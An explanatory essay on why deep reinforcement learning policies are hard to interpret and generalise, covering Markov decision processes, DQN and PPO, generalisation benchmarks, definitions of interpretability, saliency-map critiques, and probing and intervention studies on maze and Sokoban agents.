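# Why deep reinforcement learning policies are hard to interpret and generalise, and what has been proposed

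## Policies, training levels and tests

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program that plays a video game or steers a simulated car, learns by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts it learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions from observations. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy. Training, rather than a programmer, produces this policy by setting the network's weights, the many numbers that determine its output for each input.

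Since 2018, researchers who would rather write policies as programs have complained that nobody can say why these neural policies act as they do, and that they often fail when the task changes slightly, say on a new race track or in a bigger maze. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) mainly objected that neural policies are hard to interpret and hard to check for desired properties, and counted easier transfer to unseen race tracks as a further benefit of their programs. Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) raised both complaints together in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*. More recently, in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) repeated the complaint about generalisation but argued that the failures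 were partly due to how researchers had trained and compared the networks. Judging these claims requires knowing exactly what a policy is supposed to do, and on which tasks.

### One small maze

In a three-by-three maze, the agent starts in the bottom left corner and the exit is in the top right. Walls fill the centre square and the square directly above it, leaving seven open squares and one sensible route: right, right, up, up.

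Researchers describe a task like this as a Markov decision process. In the version that Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, use, it has five parts:

- The states are the situations the agent can be in. In the maze these are the seven open squares.
- The actions are up, down, left and right.
- The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action. In this maze everything is certain, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it stood. On an icy floor "right" might work only nine times in ten.
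- The reward function assigns a number to each move: 1 for reaching the exit, 0 for anything else.
- The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Let it be 0.9.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. How the agent got to its square makes no difference.

A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. For the maze it could be a short table with a row per square. The return is what the policy earns over an episode, that is, over one attempt from start to finish. It adds up the rewards and multiplies each by γ once for every step of delay:

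G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The direct route takes four moves and the only reward comes with the fourth, so its return is 0.9³, or 0.729. A policy that walks into the left wall forever has a return of zero. The aim of reinforcement learning is to find a policy with the highest expected return. The return is averaged in this way because transitions, starting positions and the policy's choices may all involve chance.

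The action value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. At the start of the maze, moving right has a value of 0.729. Moving left wastes a step against the wall, which lowers the value to 0.9⁴, or 0.656. Moving up leads into a dead end and adds two steps, so its value is 0.9⁵, or 0.590. An agent that has these values for every state can use them as a policy by picking the action with the largest value.

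Action values also hang together in a way that makes them learnable. The value of an action equals the immediate reward plus γ times the best value available in the next state, averaged over chance. This is the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in it. For example, if the agent moves up from the start, its best next action is to come back down, which is worth 0.656. Moving up is therefore worth 0.9 times 0.656, or 0.590, as before.

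In practice, the agent often sees less than the full state. For example, if it sees only the squares next to it, two corners of a maze can look the same. This setting is called a partially observable Markov decision process. The policy then chooses actions based on the current observation, and may also use a memory of earlier ones.

### How reward changes the weights

A table works for seven squares but not for a video game screen. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) gave their agent the last four frames of a game, each reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels, or 28,224 numbers in total. No table can hold a row for every such input, so they used a neural network instead. Unlike changing one entry in a table, which leaves the other entries as they were, changing a network's weights changes its output for many inputs at once, including inputs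 that never came up in training. This is how a neural policy generalises, whether well or badly.

The deep Q-network (DQN) of Mnih and colleagues learns action values. The network receives the screen and outputs its current estimate of Q for each action. Suppose that in the maze it estimates the value of moving right from the start at 0.50, and the best value in the next square at 0.70. The agent moves right and gets no reward. By the Bellman equation, the first estimate should have been 0 + 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.63, so it was 0.13 too low. The algorithm squares this error, computes how each weight contributed to it, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. Because only the last step before the exit yields a reward, the estimated value of that step rises first, then that of the step before it, and so on back to the start.

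Two further details of DQN affect what an agent sees. It stores its past moves and learns from random samples of them, because consecutive screens are nearly identical and would otherwise dominate the learning. It also sometimes acts at random to explore. Mnih and colleagues reduced the share of random actions from 100% to 10% over the first million frames.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts action probabilities directly. The agent plays for a while with its current policy. The algorithm then estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better or worse the action turned out than expected from that state. It changes the weights to make actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

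Several updates on the same batch of experience can push the policy much too far. To prevent this, PPO removes any incentive to move the ratio between an action's new probability and its old one beyond a set margin. For example, if an action with a probability of 0.25 turned out well and the margin is 0.2, that batch gives no incentive to raise the action's probability above 0.30. PPO has lasted long enough that *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), as its title suggests, still sets out to replace this margin.

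In both algorithms, the designers choose the reward, the network's general shape and the training levels, and training then sets the weights. No one specifies what the network should attend to in the image. This is one reason why complaints that policies are hard to interpret and that they generalise poorly so often come up together.

### Levels and the generalisation gap

A policy that solves one maze may not work in others. In the example maze, the fixed instruction "right, right, up, up" earns the highest possible return and is easy to understand, but it fails if a wall is added in the right-hand column. A policy can therefore be fully interpretable without generalising, which is a reason to treat interpretability and generalisation as separate problems.

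Studying generalisation requires many mazes, which a generator can supply. From a number called the seed, it builds a three-by-three maze with its own walls, start and exit. Each maze is a level, and the task is the whole distribution of levels that the generator can produce. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calls whatever identifies the level the "context", and the collection of levels a "contextual Markov decision process". *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) writes each state as a pair: a context that stays fixed throughout the episode, and a remainder that changes from step to step. In the maze, the context is the layout and the remainder is the agent's current square. A new context may change the level's rewards, transitions, starting position or appearance, but not the set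 of actions.

Training then uses a limited set of levels and testing uses others. The survey by Kirk and colleagues restricts itself to the "zero-shot" case, in which the policy gets no further training on the test levels, though it may remember what has happened earlier in the same episode. The usual measure of failure is the generalisation gap:

generalisation gap = average return on training levels − average return on unseen levels

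Suppose an agent trained on four mazes earns returns of 0.729, 0.729, 0.656 and 0.590 in them, an average of 0.676. In four new mazes, it earns 0.729 and 0.590 in two and 0 in the other two, where it never finds the exit. Its average in the new mazes is 0.330, about half its training average, and the gap is 0.676 − 0.330 = 0.346.

A poor policy can have a small gap. An agent that never finds an exit has a gap of zero, and one that moves at random has a gap near zero. If policy A averages 0.70 in training and 0.50 on new levels, while policy B averages 0.40 and 0.35, B has the smaller gap (0.05 against 0.20) but does worse on the new levels. The gap also misleads when the test levels happen to be easier than the training levels, or when the two sets use different reward scales. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging methods first by their return on the test levels and using the gap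 as a supplement. They consider the gap useful when someone needs assurance that a deployed policy will not do much worse than it did in training. Their advice seems right, and readers also need the two averages to interpret the gap.

### New levels and unfamiliar ones

An "unseen" test level can come from the same distribution as the training levels or from outside it. The generator can keep producing three-by-three mazes, most of which the agent will not have seen, but they come from the training distribution. A nine-by-nine maze is out-of-distribution, because the generator could never have produced it. The most important examples in the debate over programmatic policies are out-of-distribution tests, on tracks with sharper bends than the training track and on grids of 100 by 100 squares after training on small ones.

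When a policy fails on new levels from the training distribution, it has at least been trained on a fair sample of such levels, which isn't guaranteed when the new levels come from a different distribution. Kirk and colleagues point out that it is easy to construct tasks in which the training levels don't determine what to do in the new ones, so no method could succeed without outside knowledge. Any claim to generalise out of distribution therefore depends on an assumption, stated or not, about what the training levels and new levels share.

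The kind of change also matters. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) separates five places where a change can enter. In the maze, the agent may start from new squares; the walls may have a new colour, so that the same state produces a different observation; the mechanism that carries out the policy's choices may develop a fault and sometimes turn "right" into "up"; the floor may become slippery; or the reward may move from the exit to another square. Wibowo and colleagues stress that success under one of these changes does not establish success under another. A policy that copes with repainted walls may fail on a slippery floor, so calling it "robust" without naming the change overstates what has been tested.

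### The test environments

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of environments. One is a collection of video games for the Atari 2600, a 1980s console. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) made hundreds of them available to learning agents through a common interface, and Mnih and colleagues used seven. Researchers train a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, notes that a DQN network trained for one game could not play another well, but the second complaint is about something else, since nobody had trained the network on the other game's rules. The trouble with Atari as a test is that the agent usually trains and is tested on the same game, so the generalisation gap is zero by construction. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), the report on a competition, calls this a significant flaw.

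That competition used Procgen as its remedy. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced Procgen as a set of 16 games in which an algorithm generates each level from a seed, varying the layout, artwork and positions of objects. The policy receives a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and has 15 actions. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes the standard protocol, in which the agent trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps in easy mode, or on 500 levels for 200 million steps in hard mode. The test levels come from the full distribution. This includes the training levels, but they are a tiny share of it, so the standard protocol in effect tests the policy on new levels from the same distribution.

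One of its games, CoinRun, first appeared in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of the level and must get past obstacles, some of them moving, to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the episode, and the agent is rewarded only for reaching the coin.

In TORCS, The Open Racing Car Simulator, the agent drives a car, and each track is a level. In the experiments of Verma and colleagues, the policy receives readings from 29 sensors and controls steering and acceleration, and the reward depends on the car's speed, angle and position on the track. They trained each policy on one track and tested it on others. Rajabpour and colleagues call these other tracks out-of-distribution. The label is reasonable where the bends are sharper than any the agent has encountered, although a single training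 level hardly forms a distribution.

Karel is a grid world with walls and movable markers. In the version Trivedi and colleagues use, the agent has five actions (move, turn left, turn right, pick up a marker, put down a marker), and their programs have five yes-or-no perceptions, such as whether the square in front is clear. These perceptions have the same form in a small grid as in one of 100 by 100 squares, but the input to a network that takes in the whole grid changes with the grid's size. Comparing these programs with such a network on larger grids therefore varies the input as well as the kind of policy.

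## What makes a policy interpretable

Policies range from the maze instruction "right, right, up, up", which is about as easy to understand as a policy can be, to a network that takes in 28,224 pixel values, which is very hard to understand. Most fall in between, and researchers disagree about them partly because they mean different things by "interpretable". In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that papers often called models interpretable without defining the word, and he distinguished four things it can mean. He wrote about models that learn from labelled examples, not reinforcement learning, but his distinctions apply to policies too.

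### Lipton's distinctions

A policy is simulatable if a person can take an observation, step through every calculation and arrive at the action in a reasonable time. Lipton notes that one can judge this by the size of the whole model or by the work needed for a single output. These measures can differ for a decision tree, which is a flowchart of tests, such as "is the car moving left?", in which each answer leads to another test or to an action. A person finds an action by following one path and can ignore most of the tree, so a large tree can still need little work for a single action.

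A policy is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. This helps people both read and change the policy. *Conservative Q-Improvement* (2019), which proposes a way to learn tree policies, gives the example of a robot whose owner goes on a diet and edits the relevant part of the robot's policy.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method. Training a linear model can be proved to converge to a unique solution, but no one can prove this for deep networks. This matters less here, because a short tree is just as easy to read even if the process that produced it is opaque.

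The last meaning is after-the-fact explanation, which leaves the model unchanged and adds an explanation such as a sentence, a similar past case or a saliency map. Lipton warns that these explanations can mislead. His examples include a reinforcement learning agent with a second model that puts the agent's strategy into words. The second model learned by imitating human players' explanations, so its sentences could sound plausible without describing how the agent chooses its actions.

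A survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), treats the first three meanings as nested, so any simulatable model must also be decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That seems wrong. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) use a network to reduce the screen of the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man to 16 numbers, then fit a decision tree that uses those numbers to copy an agent's choices. In one example, the tree selects action 7 because feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. Anyone can follow these steps, so the tree is simulatable, but it is not decomposable because nobody knows what feature 13 measures, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge.

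### Verifying and predicting

People also confuse interpretability with formal verifiability. A policy is formally verifiable if software can prove that it has some property in every state of a given region. For example, a solver might search for any state in which a spacecraft is close to the ground and its policy pushes it downwards. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the guarantee holds even if nobody understands the policy. Conversely, a rule such as "turn right unless there is a wall" is easy to understand, but understanding it does not prove that it leads to the exit of every maze.

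A policy can also be predictable without being interpretable. One of the Ms. Pac-Man agents in *ReShap* chose action 8 in all 173,506 states that Qian and colleagues recorded. Anyone who watched this agent for a minute could predict its actions, but they couldn't say why the network always picks that action or whether it would pick another one in a state that never came up. Predictions from past behaviour become less reliable as new states differ more from past ones, as they do when a policy meets unfamiliar levels.

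Even a simulatable policy can be hard to predict many steps ahead, because each action depends on the state that earlier actions led to. To address this, *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (2021) builds trees that quantitatively predict a policy's future behaviour.

### The argument that neural policies are opaque

Researchers often call neural policies "black boxes" without spelling out the argument. It seems to run as follows:

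1. A neural policy has too many weights for a person to follow.
2. Its features have no names.
3. It spreads information over many units, so examining them one at a time reveals little.
4. The reasons for its actions lie in future reward, or in its memory of past observations, and not in the present observation.
5. Therefore, nobody can say why a neural policy acts as it does.

The networks people complain about are too large for a person to work through by hand. A single unit connected to every pixel of the Atari input needs 28,224 weights, and a person doing one multiplication every five seconds would need 39 hours to compute its output. This objection applies to large models of any kind, and Lipton argues that deep trees and unwieldy lists of rules can be less transparent than a compact network.

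The point about names is weaker than it looks. Lipton replies that deep networks usually work on raw inputs, which people can understand, while linear models often need heavily engineered features to compete. A person can recognise a ghost on a game screen, for example. The units inside the network lack names, but researchers can sometimes supply them. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) derives logical rules from the responses of a driving network's units, and reports a test in which 10 people used the rules to guess how the car would steer next. The paper calls this a minimal experiment, so it shows little more than that the approach is possible.

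Spread-out information causes a similar problem in simple models. In Lipton's example of a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and poor immunity, so reading that weight on its own would mislead. How widely a particular network spreads its information is an empirical question, which researchers study by tracing computations through its units.

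Only the premise about future reward and memory is specific to sequential decisions. In the maze, moving right from the start is worth 0.729 because the exit is four moves away. A table with the row "bottom left: go right" is perfectly simulatable but contains nothing about the exit. So the premise is true, but it applies to tables, trees and programs as much as to networks. A deep Q-network offers more than the table in one respect, because it outputs an estimated return for each action.

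When a network has memory, that memory is harder to interpret than a program's. A program can store what it remembers in a variable called "marker seen", while a network stores a list of unlabelled numbers. A policy may also have no lasting plan to discover. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), people worked alongside an agent that spoke its intentions aloud. The part of the policy that set these intentions committed to them for only one time step, so people heard a sample of its momentary intentions rather than a plan.

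The argument therefore works against large neural policies if "say why" means following the calculation. But replacing the network with a program doesn't by itself help if the phrase means explaining why the action is a good one.

### A large tree against a small network

A full decision tree 12 tests deep has 4,095 tests and 4,096 leaves. A neural network with two inputs, three hidden units and two possible actions has 12 weights. Which is more interpretable?

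A person finds one action in the tree by making 12 comparisons. In the network, they do 12 multiplications and seven additions, set any negative hidden values to zero and compare the two results, so the tree is somewhat easier. But the whole network fits on a postcard, while reading every test in the tree at five seconds each takes almost six hours. The tree is more decomposable, because a hidden unit in the network mixes the two inputs, but only if the tree's tests use named quantities such as height and speed.

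Whether a large decision tree is interpretable depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone investigating a single crash needs to follow only one path through the tree, but someone asking whether the policy could ever cause a crash has to consider the whole tree. This supports Lipton's conclusion that anyone making a claim about interpretability should define the term first. Some researchers avoid the problem by keeping their trees small. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for instance, limits the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

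### Measuring simulatability without people

Testing policies on people is expensive, so in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) looked for measurements that a computer could take instead. They started with neural policies that others had trained on 16 tasks: eight classic control problems, four simulated robots and four Atari games. They then trained about 40,000 smaller "student" policies to copy them, including about 35,000 for the control problems but only 400 for Atari. The students were linear policies, decision trees, oblique trees (whose tests combine several features) and small networks. In the Atari games, the students received object properties instead of pixels.

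Next, Kohler and colleagues rewrote the students as plain Python, with every operation written out in sequence. They call this "unfolding". One of their examples is a linear policy for MountainCar, a task in which a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley. With p for position and v for velocity, the policy computes three scores and takes the action with the highest:

push left = 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575

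coast = −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.630

push right = −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

At p = −0.5, with the car moving right at v = 0.01, the scores are −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the policy pushes right. If the car is moving left at the same speed, the scores are 0.40, −0.75 and 0.35, so it pushes left. At this position, the policy pushes left only if the car is already moving left faster than about 0.009. Anyone can work this out with a calculator, but the three lines don't include the reason it is a good idea, which lies in the physics of the valley.

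Kohler and colleagues scored each program on two measures, which match Lipton's two ways of judging simulatability. They used the time a processor takes to compute one action as a proxy for the work a person would do to find it, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole program. Unfolding was necessary because without it, policies of the same class got almost the same scores however many parameters they had.

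Trees did better than networks on time, but networks sometimes did better on size than trees with a similar number of parameters. No single class of policy gave the best balance of simplicity and return on every task. A small network did best on LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, and a tree did best on Pong.

On Pong, only students above a certain level of simplicity solved the game. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity can act as regularisation by stopping a policy from fitting accidental details, and that this could help it generalise. That may be right, but they tested the students on the same games used for training, so the Pong result provides no evidence about new levels.

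No student solved Seaquest, whose state has 180 dimensions. The small networks failed as well as the trees, so the problem was not specific to trees. The largest trees had only 128 nodes, and a larger one might have succeeded, though it would have been less simulatable.

These proxies don't measure whether the features mean anything to a reader. Replacing "s[1]" with "velocity" would make a program easier to understand but, if anything, add bytes. Inference time probably understates the advantage of trees, because a processor multiplies by 30.830 about as easily as it compares two numbers, and a person does not. Unfolding also unfairly penalises programs with loops, because a person can understand "keep moving until you reach a wall" without reading the same instruction 50 times. Kohler and colleagues acknowledge that their size measure would change from step to step for programs whose loops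 depend on the state, which is a serious limitation for comparing networks with programs.

They also did not test any people. They argue that their scores agree with earlier user studies, which favoured trees over models with equations. They also ran 500 random verification queries per environment on the student networks, and found that verification time rose steeply as the networks scored worse. But we would expect verification time to track the scores, because inference time, bytes and verification time all grow with the number of weights. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) builds on their work and also measures the number of leaves in a tree. It reports that pruning reduced a tree for balancing a pole on a cart from eight leaves to six with no loss of performance, and concludes that controlled user studies are still necessary.

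### The cost of answering questions about a model

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proposes a mathematical alternative. It defines one class of models as more interpretable than another if a computer can more easily answer questions about individual decisions made by models in that class. The models it considers take yes-or-no features and give a yes-or-no output, such as whether to fire an engine.

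The table gives their results for four questions. "Polynomial" means the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For the other entries, no known method guarantees this, and most computer scientists believe none exists. They also believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete and #P-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

| Question | Decision trees | Single-layer networks | Multilayer networks |
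|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to the input that would change the output? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do these features settle the output, whatever the others are? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of features that settles the output? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If these features are fixed, how many inputs give "yes"? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

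How hard it is to find the smallest input change that alters a policy's output depends on the policy's structure. In a tree, a computer can work upwards from the leaves, noting at each test the fewest changes that would lead to a different output. In a single-layer network, it can rank the features by how strongly they support the output and flip the strongest first. In a multilayer network, features interact, so the best combination to flip may not consist of the individually strongest features, and the computer may have to search through combinations.

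Multilayer networks are at least as hard as the other two classes on every one of these questions, which supports the common view that they are hard to interpret. A person can easily trace a tree's path to a decision, but finding the shortest sufficient reason for that decision can be intractable even for a tree. Barceló and colleagues also show that, under certain assumptions, finding the smallest change is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six, which suggests that deeper networks are harder to interpret.

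All of this concerns the worst case in a class of models. A network with ten yes-or-no inputs has only 1,024 possible input combinations, so a computer can answer any of the four questions by trying them all. The worst case may also involve inputs that never occur. This matters for policies because an agent never sees most combinations of pixels. *Hard to Explain* (2024) adapts the questions to account for which inputs belong to the model's distribution.

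Barceló and colleagues' measure seems closer to verifiability than to simulatability. Whether certain features settle the output is the kind of question a verifier answers, and even when a computer can answer it quickly, a person may not understand the model. Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability.

### What people can do with an explanation

The direct way to test simulatability is to give people a policy and a state and ask them for the action. Qian and colleagues did this with 50 participants and a tree for Ms. Pac-Man, but their study is weak evidence. The printed tree is cut down to three levels, while the returns they report come from the full tree. The questions don't fit the printed tree either, because they give values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the tree begins by testing feature 13. The values do fit a tree in an earlier version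 of the work, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2025), which tested 30 people trained in reinforcement learning. In either version, a correct answer shows that someone can compare unlabelled numbers with thresholds.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, set a more demanding test. They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents with rewards for four different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. They then showed 100 participants a game state with an explanation of an agent's behaviour and asked which goal the agent was pursuing. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

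Participants correctly identified the agent's goal 53.0% of the time after seeing a video of it acting in a similar situation. With a forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps, they were right 34.9% of the time, mostly because the agent that sought to lose a life was the only one with negative rewards. The figure was 28.7% with a description of the agent's next action and 22.5% with a saliency map. Being told exactly what the agent would do next therefore barely helped. However, participants saw only one state at a time, never a whole policy, so someone who could read the full program might do better.

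Towers and colleagues also asked participants how well they understood each explanation and how easy they found it to identify the goals. Neither rating correlated with accuracy. Participants shown descriptions of the next action were less accurate the more confident they felt. This is a problem for studies that rely on ratings. In *CausalXRL* (2026), for example, participants rated whether they felt able to anticipate the agents' next moves, which doesn't show whether they could.

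Some explanations do help people predict how agents will behave. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested explanations of how tasks depended on each other and which outcomes were uncertain, using scenarios such as a search and rescue mission with four agents and four tasks. Participants predicted what would happen more accurately with these explanations than with a baseline that described each agent separately. Correcting a policy is a further step than predicting its behaviour. Towers and colleagues present their test as a simulation of debugging, but their participants only had to name the goal and never had to edit a policy.

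## What can be read from a trained network

Pictures of what a neural policy responds to have led researchers to explanations of its behaviour that did not hold up. But in two fairly small networks, researchers have found where the network represents a goal or a plan, and have changed the agent's behaviour by editing that representation.

### Blurring the screen

A saliency map is a picture marking the parts of an image to which a policy's output is most sensitive. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, drew one for agents that play Atari games as follows:

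1. Take the current frame, an image of 80 by 80 pixels, and record the network's score for each action.
2. Blur a small patch of the frame and leave the rest sharp. If the patch covers the ball in Pong, the ball becomes a smudge and the network has less information about where it is.
3. Run the network on the blurred frame and record the scores again.
4. Square the change in each score, add up the squares and halve the total. This is the saliency of the patch.
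5. Repeat with the patch centred on every fifth pixel across and down, which takes 256 blurred frames, and colour each part of the screen according to its saliency.

Suppose the scores for "up", "down" and "stay" are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and blurring the ball changes them to 1.2, 1.4 and 0.5. The ball's saliency is then (0.64 + 0.16 + 0) / 2 = 0.40. If blurring an empty corner does not change the scores, the corner's saliency is zero.

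Greydanus and colleagues tested whether saliency maps could expose a policy that plays well for the wrong reasons. They trained networks to copy an expert player and added pixels at the top of the screen that revealed the expert's move. Control networks saw random values in those pixels. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the maps clearly distinguished them in all three games. They also asked 31 students which of two Breakout agents had the more robust strategy. The share who correctly chose the control agent was 35.5% after plain videos and 58.1% after videos with saliency maps. Every student saw the plain videos first, so a second look may account for some of the improvement.

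This was an easy case for a saliency map because the cue appeared in its own part of the screen. People usually want to know something less visible, such as whether an agent is aiming at a target.

### Changing the game

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined a pool of 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. Those 11 papers contained 46 claims, 40 of which went beyond what the agent "focused" on and proposed an explanation of what it had learned. Only three of the 46 claims came with any further evidence, which in one case was more saliency maps.

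Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own, including a popular one about Breakout. In this game, a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, and a good agent often digs a tunnel through to the other side. Saliency maps highlight the area around the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at it. If so, the maps should highlight the tunnel about as strongly wherever it is. The researchers shifted the whole wall sideways, using a version of the game that let them move objects. Saliency around the tunnel fell when the wall moved left and rose when it moved right. The paddle was on the right. To check whether the paddle's position explained this, they moved the ball and paddle to the left as well, but the original pattern did not return.

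In saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues altered the score in four ways, including freezing it and making it count down from 3,000. The agent earned less, often because it died early, and the size of the drop depended on the change. But the score was about as salient as in the normal game. The maps correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, but not which changes would badly harm its play.

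Atrey and colleagues also tested the impression that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and saliency ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across five enemies. They call this no correlation, but that is slightly too strong because one enemy had a statistically significant correlation of −0.28. When the researchers moved the enemies, however, every correlation was within 0.07 of zero.

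These are only three explanations, tested on agents from one training method. The Breakout result also doesn't prove that the agent never aims at tunnels. It may have learned to aim at them only where it usually digs them, which would be a failure of the policy to generalise and not a fault in the map. Even so, Atrey and colleagues seem right to recommend using saliency maps as a source of hypotheses and not as explanations. Blurring a patch of the input provides causal evidence only about pixels. It can show that the ball's pixels affect the action, but not that the agent is aiming. The network may also respond oddly to partly blurred frames, which never occur in the game.

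### Probes and interventions

To find out about something like aiming, researchers have to examine the network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes an input. They use two methods, probing and intervention.

A probe is a small model that predicts a concept from a network's activations. For a maze-solving network, researchers could record the activations at many steps, label each record with the direction of the exit, and fit weights so that weighted sums of the activations predict the label. If the probe also predicts the direction in new mazes, the activations contain information about the exit.

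However, the probe might have learned to find the exit by itself. Researchers guard against this by keeping the probe simple and comparing it with one that receives the original image. The network may also contain the information without using it, in which case changing that information would not change the network's actions.

Researchers can intervene on a network's activations to test whether they affect the agent's behaviour. For example, they can change the activations to indicate an exit on the left, let the rest of the network run as usual, and watch whether the agent goes left. If it does, those activations help to cause its choice, which successful prediction from the activations could not establish. A large enough change to any activations will disrupt behaviour, so researchers need to compare the intervention with random changes of similar size. A failed intervention is only weak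 evidence that the network doesn't use the information, since it may also store that information elsewhere.

### Redirecting a maze agent

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) intervened on a network that other researchers had trained with PPO on 100,000 Procgen mazes. The network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, each of which applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. The agent earned its reward by reaching a piece of cheese, which during training was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right corner. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

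Mini and colleagues first tried to predict the agent's choice without looking inside the network. They used about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. A simple statistical model using three distances, such as the distance from this square to the cheese, predicted the choice correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

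They then examined a layer about halfway through the network, where the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. Each position in a grid corresponds to a region of the maze. They looked at the channels for mazes with the cheese in different places and found 11 in which the high values moved with the cheese.

To test whether these channels mattered, they ran the network on one maze but replaced the 11 channels' values with those from another. The agent's most likely move at the dividing square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, by representing where the cheese is.

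The best-known result came from Mini and colleagues, who set one activation in one channel to 5.5 and left the other 32,767 in the layer unchanged. The agent often walked to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation and ignored the real cheese. It was harder to redirect towards places far from its usual route to the top right.

They measured this control as the geometric mean of the probabilities of each move on the direct path to a target. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These are typical probabilities for a single move, not success rates for reaching the target. If every move on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the agent would follow the whole path only about 1% of the time, though it might still arrive by a longer route.

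Moving the real cheese steered the agent better than either edit did. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of tracking the cheese, which they did not identify. They also computed the difference between the activations with and without cheese. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. If the difference represented how strongly the agent was drawn to cheese, adding it should make the agent seek it more. They could therefore partly control the agent's goal with an incomplete account of how the network represents it. The 11 channels are less than a tenth of those in a single layer.

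### Plans in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and a good player has to think ahead. Several researchers have studied a network called DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM) that learns the game from reward, without a built-in model of the rules or a planning procedure. It has three layers of 32 channels, and each channel is laid out like the board. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move and carries its activations over to the next move. It solves more levels if it has to wait a few steps before moving, which made researchers suspect that it was planning.

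In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) fitted probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it and the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. A probe could also predict "never". Each probe had only 160 weights and used only the activations at that square, but did far better than probes that received the board itself. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually joined into routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and some changed when they ran into an obstacle.

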